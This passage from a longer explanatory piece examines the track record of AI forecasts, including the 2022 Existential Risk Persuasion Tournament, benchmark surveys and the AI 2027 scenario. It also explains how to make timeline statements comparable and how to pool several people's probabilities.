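The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, which results in a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure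 fantasy". That counts against Marcus's judgment of AI's abilities, but not against his judgment on other subjects, such as whether AI will kill everyone.

#### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters also made this mistake before the period Todd's review covers, which was short and might have been unusually hard to forecast because AI sped up. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to AI achievements that later happened.

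| Achievement | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Someone who gave every possible advance a 100% chance would look perfect on these four questions, because all four advances happened. The climate questions are a useful check because most of the advances they covered did not happen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from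 superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

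### What they got right

Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters agreed with him that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. This result doesn't yet favour Narayanan over Kokotajlo, because both expected the economy to look ordinary through 2027.

One group also forecast AI's abilities well. The research organisation Epoch AI checked a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025, and wrote up the results with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey.

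| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, two were fairly close, and one was 20 points too low. The forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierMath, this group expected 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd later gave only 32% for a year after that.

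The participants were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Cotra, who finished third, works on AI forecasting for a living. Those who answered late were also lucky, because during the survey OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and left them much less to extrapolate.

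The same people did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by saying 50% every time, although three questions are too few to prove much.

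### How fast is the world moving compared with *AI 2027*?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told one detailed story about the next few years in *AI 2027*. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so they thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it. Their probabilities could still be sound if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027.

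*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures the pace of events relative to the AI 2027 scenario, because a story has no Brier score. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reached $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached it in October, so two months of predicted growth took about six, a pace of roughly a third. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

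The AI Futures Project combined all the measures and put the pace at about 65% in February 2026. By August its estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. Some of the rise may be because the group had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the list. One of these was a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, when the best model had reached only 74.5%.

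The result for the length of tasks AI can complete was more awkward. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of the group's original model but only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both. Still, a group that grades its own work has many small choices to make, and an outsider would trust the 70–90% figure more if someone else had made them.

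In November the group found that it had underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress, the part of the story that matters most to it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one. METR's figures have a wide margin of error, so the true lead could be much smaller or larger than five months. But the forecast missed in the same direction as the others, even though the group already expected faster progress than almost anyone.

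The scenario's least accurate predictions were about people and governments. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The group considers its prediction about public attention to AI its biggest error. The survey used to measure this showed no progress, although the group thinks AI had become more prominent and that it may have picked the wrong measure.

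### Why did the famous predictions fail?

Readers who follow the news may have the opposite impression, that people who make predictions about AI are always too excited. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) supports that impression. The website collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 4, 2026, five of its 11 predictions had come due, and only one of those five had come true.

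| Prediction | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky, in a bet with Christiano | Hit |
| AI outperforms radiologists within five years of 2016 | Hinton | Miss |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Amodei | Miss |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Miss |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Miss |

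Five verdicts are a small sample. Even if half of all such predictions came true, there would be about a 19% chance of one hit or none among five. "Loudest" is also a loose rule for choosing claims, and the list changes. The AI Forecast Ledger had 12 predictions in mid-August.

Some of the verdicts depend on how the Ledger interpreted the claim. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon outperform them. The Ledger tested this by counting radiologists in the United States, and found that their number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. This shows that his advice was bad, but not that his forecast was wrong, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better. Yudkowsky's hit is also less clear than it looks, because his bet shows only that he thought a gold medal was more likely than Christiano did, not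 that he expected one.

Even so, the four misses are real, and they are compatible with Todd's findings. His panel forecasts came from hundreds of mostly cautious people who answered whatever the institute asked, whereas the Ledger picked famous people making claims bold enough to attract attention. Todd agrees that company leaders were too optimistic, but he thinks they were only slightly so. He reckons that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener who allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's claim about code may be an example of a prediction that was only slightly early, since Narayanan says many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code. Hinton's claim about radiologists is not, because they were still in short supply nine years later.

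Scoring a forecast as a hit or miss also doesn't show how far off it was. Suppose an executive predicted that AI would reach some milestone in December 2025, a panel predicted December 2029, and AI reached it in June 2026. The executive missed the deadline, but only by six months, while the panel was off by three and a half years.

Even Brier scores depend on the deadline in the question. As an invented example, suppose the executive had given a 90% chance of the milestone by December 2025 and 95% by December 2026, while the panel had given 5% and 15%.

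| Question | Did it happen? | Executive's Brier score | Panel's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2025? | No | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
| By December 2026? | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.72 |

The executive looks foolish on the first question and the panel on the second, though neither changed their mind in between. A fair score would cover many deadlines, including some that are far off when the forecasters answer.

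Most of the panel's clear underestimates were about tests and revenue, while three of the Ledger's four misses were about AI taking over people's work. Epoch AI quotes Patel's observation that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the slower rate that people with long timelines expect. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because customers have paid for AI much sooner than nearly all forecasters expected.

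### Why does AI defeat good forecasters?

Superforecasters are good at predicting elections and wars, and some AI systems now are too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from luck. In spring 2025, they had won by about 20 points per question. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that a year earlier he thought AI systems couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

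But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI itself a "forecasting anomaly". Top forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he has some interest in the view that others' forecasts were too slow, but the scores above support him.

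Part of the reason is probably that good forecasters have learned to expect little change. In a given year, most potential wars don't start and most proposed laws don't pass, which is why always predicting no change did so well in the tournament. On AI benchmarks, that habit leads forecasters to predict too little progress.

Todd thinks he also misread how scores grow. When a model improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can be the same size of step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who sees the first rise of two points and expects two more every six months will forecast 10%. (The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, so this works only for the early part of the climb.)

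The trend itself was harder for him to judge. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its old rate. He often forecast a rate halfway between the two. That was reasonable, but the faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too slow. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

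Epoch AI read the reasons that some forecasters gave for their answers about Cybench. Several had discussed how hard the problems were instead of extending the trend in past scores. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. Good political forecasters also reason about incentives, but here it made the forecasts less accurate.

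AI forecasters probably share these habits because they learn from what people have written. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think there is an anomaly to explain. A good forecaster who gives many events a 10% chance should expect a tenth of them to happen. If the tournament's four AI results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by superforecasters' probabilities (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) and 1 in 500 by those of experts in the field. But the results weren't independent. If one burst of progress caused them all, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, which was 2.3% (about 1 in 43) for superforecasters and about 1 in 12 for the experts in the field, so a careful forecaster could be that unlucky once.

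Forecasting errors that persist for years are harder to attribute to bad luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that compared forecasts of benchmark scores with results from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. So people can learn to forecast AI better, and following the field closely seems to help. Higher forecasts are not always more accurate, though. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of what both the survey's forecasters and Kokotajlo's group predicted, even though it was the benchmark that many companies were trying hardest to beat.

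### Does any of this bear on p(doom)?

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of existential risk, both for AI and for the other dangers. The accurate forecasters did not share a view, so identifying them does not give a single estimate of extinction to adopt.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill. Luck would hide much of any real difference in skill between participants, so any link between skill and p(doom) would look smaller than it is. Many of the questions were also about subjects like hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on those is little evidence of how well someone understands AI.

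Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about how to interpret benchmark scores. Erdil has long timelines partly because he doesn't think high scores bring full automation much closer, so he could forecast every score correctly and still disagree with Kokotajlo about when it will arrive.

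Three-quarters of the people in that survey also gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who read a newsletter about AI forecasting probably know a lot about benchmarks and have also heard many arguments for danger. Their accuracy could come entirely from their knowledge of benchmarks, so it may not support their fear.

Underestimating AI's speed matters for risk estimates about the next few years. If Hubinger had expected powerful AI to take 20 years and then learned that it would take three, his risk estimate for the coming decade should rise. It matters much less for estimates that run to 2100. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's two-month collaboration, mostly superforecasters, ended with a risk estimate of 0.12% while giving a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly every field by 2100. If they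 became certain of it and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise only to 0.13% (0.12 ÷ 0.9). The true rise should be somewhat larger, because an earlier arrival would leave more years for something to go wrong. But most of their disagreement with the worried side is about what happens after AI overtakes people, and no benchmark has tested that.

Forecasters who do well on technology have a weaker record on politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checks the scenario about 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would learn to reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. He was wrong that AI propaganda would surge, that AI would change many people's political views, and that the internet would split into separate ideological worlds. The State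 of AI Report's predictions show the same pattern. With half marks for partial hits, they scored 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics, though only four were about geopolitics.

Kokotajlo's record is therefore a good reason to take seriously his predictions of when AI will gain new abilities, but a much weaker reason to accept his view of how governments will respond. The superforecasters' record should make people doubt their predicted dates for AI, but it doesn't show that the danger is greater than the superforecasters think.

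More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

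## How can statements about timing be made comparable?

The tournament's question about Bostrom names an event and a deadline because the institute has to score it. People who give dates on podcasts are rarely so careful. Before comparing two dates, a reader should check five things:

- the event, since "AGI" and "full automation" can each mean several different milestones
- the statistic, which may be the speaker's most likely year, the median, or the chance by some deadline
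- the conditions, such as whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down
- the day the speaker made the statement
- the wording of the question, if the speaker was answering one

A speaker's forecast can shift by years depending on which event it refers to, even when their view of AI stays the same. Around spring 2025, while still at Epoch AI, Erdil compared timelines with his colleague Matthew Barnett on its podcast and said it was important to clarify "timelines on what". Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years, and economic growth above 5% a year in about 35. Barnett expected AI capable of driving 30% annual growth to arrive in 10 to 15 years. But he put the growth itself about 20 years away, because he was only 70–80% sure that such AI would produce it.

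Simple arithmetic reproduces Barnett's gap. Suppose the AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, with a median of 12.5 years, and a 75% chance of producing the growth immediately. The chance of the growth reaches 50% only when the chance that the AI has arrived reaches 67% (0.5 ÷ 0.75), which takes just under 20 years.

### The most likely year is not the median

The *mode* of a timeline is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Here is an invented timeline, as someone might have given it at the start of 2025:

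| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 12% | 17% |
| 2027 | 20% | 37% |
| 2028 | 15% | 52% |
| 2029 | 10% | 62% |
| 2030 | 8% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | – |

The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2028. They differ because the timeline is skewed, since AGI can't arrive before today but could take decades longer than expected. Someone with this timeline can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and also that AGI probably won't arrive by the end of 2027. An average date wouldn't help, because none exists if AGI might never arrive.

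Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved to 2028 while his group was writing *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the group kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander, who wrote the introduction, had a later median than Kokotajlo and suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that he saw about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

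Nine months later, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that they compared his old mode with a new median. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. The delay measured from his 2027 mode is about three and a half years. The newspapers were right that he now expected AGI later, but their comparison exaggerated the change by a year.

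They also attributed the wrong person's numbers to him. The group's website showed dates from a computer model that used the assumptions of his colleague Eli Lifland. Lifland's own median for AGI was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out some of the ways AI would speed up its own progress.

### Old statements go out of date quickly

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022, then moved to 2028 in February 2025, the end of 2029 that August, and December 2030 in January 2026. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. If Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance at 50% or higher, his median was about three years earlier than it had been in January. Some of that change may come from the November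 post's assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Other commentators changed their forecasts too. Patel wrote on November 13 that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. Erdil's median for AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away in November 2023 (roughly 2063) and 30 years away in spring 2025 (roughly 2055). His latest median for full automation is 2040. An article that compared Erdil's 2025 view with Patel's from November 2026 would make them look much further apart than they are.

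### Turning a statement into points on a curve

The last column of the invented table gives points on a *cumulative curve*, which shows, for each date, the chance that the event has happened by then. The curve starts at zero for an event that hasn't happened and can never fall. Many different kinds of statement can become points on it:

- "My median is 2040" means 50% by 2040. The AI Futures Project takes a bare year to mean the middle of that year.
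- "One in three within a year" means 33% by the same day next year.
- "More likely than not in 2027" means more than 50% by the end of 2027.
- "I expect it by 2030" probably means more than 50%, but the deadline could be either the start or the end of 2030.

"2027 is the most likely year" means only that the cumulative probability curve rises more in 2027 than in any other year, so it doesn't give a point on the curve.

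Here are the main statements of November 2026 in this form:

| Speaker and day | Event | Condition | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 10 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Patel, November 13 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | none stated | probably above 50% by 2030 |
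| Christiano, November 16 | superintelligence, much better than people at almost everything | nobody slows down | about 33% by mid-November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 27 | full automation of AI research | none stated | slightly above 50% by the end of 2027 |
| Erdil, November 27 | software-only singularity | none stated | 10–20% by late November 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel's summary, November 27 | full automation | none stated | 50% by 2040 |

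Kokotajlo's row probably has an unstated condition, that there will be no slowdown. He mentioned a slowdown only when he talked about losing control of AI, but his group's forecast for automating AI research, published 17 days earlier, assumed there wouldn't be one.

### Which of these can a reader compare?

The cleanest comparison is between Erdil and Kokotajlo on the software-only singularity, the intelligence explosion that needs no new chips. Erdil gave his own 10–20% and put Kokotajlo above 50%, for the same event over the same three years. Kokotajlo's own account is consistent with that. He thought automation of AI research might slip to 2028 or 2029, and that progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot afterwards. If he gave automation an 80% chance by late 2029 and a large acceleration a 70% chance after that, the result would be 56%. (Both of those figures are invented.)

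The forecasts from Christiano and Kokotajlo's group are also similar enough to compare after a small adjustment. Both assume no slowdown, but Christiano's year ends six weeks before the end of 2027. If the chance stays constant from month to month, extending his forecast to the end of 2027 raises it from 33% to about 37%. His definition of superintelligence also seems stricter than the group's milestone, so his chance for their milestone should be at least that high. Christiano's estimate falls inside the group's range, so they disagree less than a reader would expect from the phrases "one in three" and "the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all" alone.

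Patel and Christiano may not disagree, because the same probability curve can pass through 33% in November 2027 and be above 50% by 2030. Patel also wrote that AI could plausibly match the best experts as early as 2027, but he didn't give that a probability.

Kokotajlo's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 can't be compared directly. Both are dates for "full automation", but Kokotajlo means the automation of AI research. Erdil's date comes from Patel's summary of the podcast, where Patel doesn't say what would be automated. If Erdil meant all work, including physical work, someone could believe both dates, for example because they expect robots to improve slowly.

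Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 raise the same problem. AI could match the best experts in every field before it can replace every plumber, so the ten years between their dates don't measure how much they disagree. They probably still disagree, since Patel expects automating AI research to bring very fast progress and Erdil thinks an explosion by late 2029 is unlikely.

#### What happened to Erdil's 10–20%

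Patel's summary also changed Erdil's forecast of an intelligence explosion. Near the start of the podcast, Erdil gave 10–20% "over the next three years", which run to late November 2029. The summary gives only the top of that range, "around 20%", and shortens the period by almost a year, to the roughly 25 months before 2029. If the risk is spread evenly over the three years, Erdil's range comes to about 7–14% before 2029, which is below the summary's 20%.

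The event also changed. Erdil was talking about a feedback loop in software. Patel replied by asking Kokotajlo about "extreme superintelligence", and the summary describes an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. These events are closely related, but superintelligence could also arrive without a software-only explosion, for example through many more chips. None of this changes the main point of the conversation, but a reader who wants to score Erdil in 2029 should use his own words.

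#### Removing a condition

Christiano's one in three applies only if nobody slows down, so comparing it with an unconditional forecast requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. If someone gives a slowdown a 30% chance and thinks it would rule out superintelligence within the year, their unconditional chance is 23% (0.7 × 33%). Someone who gives a slowdown a 60% chance would get 13%. Two people can therefore agree about the technology and still give different unconditional forecasts, because one thinks governments or companies are more likely to slow it down.

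### How a median of 2040 fits with a real chance before 2030

Erdil's median of 2040 can look inconsistent with his 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years, because the median seems to mean that AI is 14 years away.

The simplest curve shows that there is no conflict. If the event has the same chance of happening in every year until it happens, and *m* is the number of years to the median, then

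P(event within *t* years) = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

Late November 2026 to the middle of 2040 is about 13.6 years. Over three years, the formula gives 1 − 0.5^(3/13.6), or about 14%, which is roughly 5% a year and close to the middle of Erdil's range.

On this curve, the first year is the most likely one. The event has about a 5% chance of happening that year and a slightly smaller chance the next, because it can happen in the second year only if it didn't happen in the first. Someone with this curve at the start of 2027 would have a median of about 2040 and a mode of 2027, the same mode as Kokotajlo's in April 2025. Two people can therefore agree on the most likely year and still disagree greatly about when to expect the event.

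The formula is only an illustration, because Erdil's two figures are about different events. He may instead see a modest chance of an explosion soon and slower progress otherwise. Suppose an explosion has a 15% chance of happening by late 2029 and would soon lead to full automation. For the total chance of full automation to reach 50% by 2040, it would need about a 41% chance of arriving during the 2030s if no explosion had happened by then (0.35 ÷ 0.85). This also fits what he said, so a median alone doesn't show how the probability is spread over the years.

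Extending a curve beyond the points someone has given is riskier. In 2018 Kokotajlo put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30%, and the AI Futures Project guesses that his median was around 2070. If the yearly chance were constant, the median would be about 2061. His 30% figure is consistent with both. The same history of his forecasts combines several events, including the "point of no return" and the automation of 99% of remote jobs, so some of the movement in his dates before 2025 may come from changes in which event he was forecasting.

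### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Wording matters even in a carefully worded survey. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, and both assumed that science would continue undisrupted.

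| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, but they came from the same pool of researchers, so the gap is much more likely to come from the wording than from a difference in expertise. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture the job that would be automated last, such as surgeon or judge, while "every task" sounds like a list of smaller problems.

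Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Wording the question differently shifted the date by more than five times as much. A headline that reports only "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore omits the survey's strongest evidence of how uncertain the answer is.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends using both questions and reporting a range. On that analysis, the researchers gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas the usual headline gives a 50% chance by almost the same year as the first date. Part of the difference comes from a separate choice to take the median of the respondents' curves instead of their average. The analysis finds that this choice has a large effect, but expresses very low confidence that it is an improvement.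 The advice to report a range is much better supported.

A question with odd wording can still reveal change if the survey team keeps asking it. AI Impacts used nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the shift to earlier forecasts between 2022 and 2023 is informative even if neither year's forecast is reliable. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports AI Impacts' 2024 survey and was published in 2026, sums up the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered before AI's big advances in mathematics in 2025 and 2026, so their answers are already a poor guide to what researchers think now.

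Two forecasts can also use the same label for different things. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), from the group that had forecast benchmark scores for 2025 fairly well. AI Impacts uses the same abbreviation, but in the AI Futures Project forecast it means AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work. The forecasters were also a different kind of group from the researchers in the 2023 survey, and they answered more than a year later. Any of these differences could account for part of the 17-year gap.

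### A share of votes mistaken for a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different kind of wording error in late 2025. An early version of its first report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute had actually asked the experts to consider slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and estimate what percentage of the panel's members would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

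A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. After another reader noticed the mismatch, the blogger titotal worked through what it meant for the panel.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20% to say it happened if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel saying it happened is then 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). An expert who understood the question should therefore answer 36%, even though they give rapid progress only a 23% chance.

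Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would have a credence in rapid progress of only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. If the panel were always unanimous and right, the credence would be 23%. We can't tell from the answers alone which figure is closer to the expert's actual credence. At least one participant also admitted misreading the question, so different experts may have been answering different questions.

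The expert's best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. If the institute uses the squared error, as it did here, the best answer is the average, 36%. If it used the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the share in the more likely case.

The institute had a good reason for its unusual question. People may still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. It also replied that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, but this result was so easy to quote because only a few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress as a whole.

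Respondents also had only three scenarios to choose from, and even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less than that still had to choose the slow scenario, so a vote shows only which of the three was closest to what the respondent expected.

The institute corrected its report in November 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But a December summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gave the figure as "only a 23% chance". titotal proposed asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, and separately how the panel would vote. The first answer would show what the experts believe, and the institute could score the second. Some of the panel's later questions avoid the problem by asking about a measurable event. In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting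 Research Institute asked when AI will be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

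## How should several people's timing judgments be combined?

Suppose three commentators give probabilities of 1%, 15% and 50% for the same event, by the same deadline and under the same conditions. *Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. For these three, the usual rules give anything from 11% to 22%.

### Three rules for a single probability

The *median* is the middle figure, here 15%.

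The *average* is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (1% + 15% + 50%) / 3 = 22%

The *geometric mean of odds* takes more work. Turn each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

The three odds are 1/99, 15/85 and 1. Their product is about 0.00178, the cube root of that is 0.121, and 0.121 / 1.121 is about 11%.

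Changing one person's answer shows how differently the rules behave:

| Forecasts | Median | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 15%, 50% | 15% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.001%, 15%, 50% | 15% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 1%, 15%, 99% | 15% | 38% | 36% |

The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. That helps in a large survey, where a few people will have misread the question or typed the wrong number. With only three people, the median discards most of the information in two of the answers.

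The average suits someone who thinks one of the three is right about how AI works but can't tell which. Its Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) is also never worse than the average of the individual scores, though the best of the three may still score better. If the event happens, the individual scores average 0.65 and the pooled 22% scores 0.61. If it doesn't, the individual scores average 0.09 and the pooled figure scores 0.05.

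The geometric mean of odds is the only one of the three rules whose result changes much when one person's answer moves from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand. It is defensible when people have good evidence for very small probabilities, as an engineer might for the failure of a tested part, but few people forecasting AI have such evidence. A single answer of 0% also makes the pooled figure zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

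The main attraction of the geometric mean of odds is consistency. Suppose all three commentators see evidence that doubles their odds. Their probabilities become 2%, 26% and 67%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 19.5%, the same as doubling the odds of the original pooled figure. The average is not consistent in this way. Averaging the three new probabilities gives about 32%, while doubling the odds of the old average, 22%, gives 36%.

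For a few commentators with rival theories, the average is usually the easiest rule to defend. But anyone combining their judgments should choose the rule before looking at the answers, since they could otherwise pick whichever rule gives the figure they prefer, whether 11% or 22%.

### Pooling whole timelines

A timeline gives a probability for every date, so there are two ways to average several of them. One is to fix a date and average the probabilities that people give for it. The other is to fix a percentile, such as the 50% point, and average the dates at which their timelines reach it. The two methods can give very different results.

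Here are two invented people, each with a bell-shaped timeline for AGI:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Person B | 2044 | 2050 | 2056 |
| Averaging the probabilities | about 2029 | 2035 | 2054 |
| Averaging the dates | 2036 | 2040 | 2044 |

Averaging the probabilities produces two humps, one around 2030 and one around 2050. Only about 1% of the probability falls between 2034 and 2040, because A thinks AGI will have arrived by then and B thinks it will still be years off. Averaging the dates produces a single hump around 2040, with 47% of the probability between 2034 and 2040.

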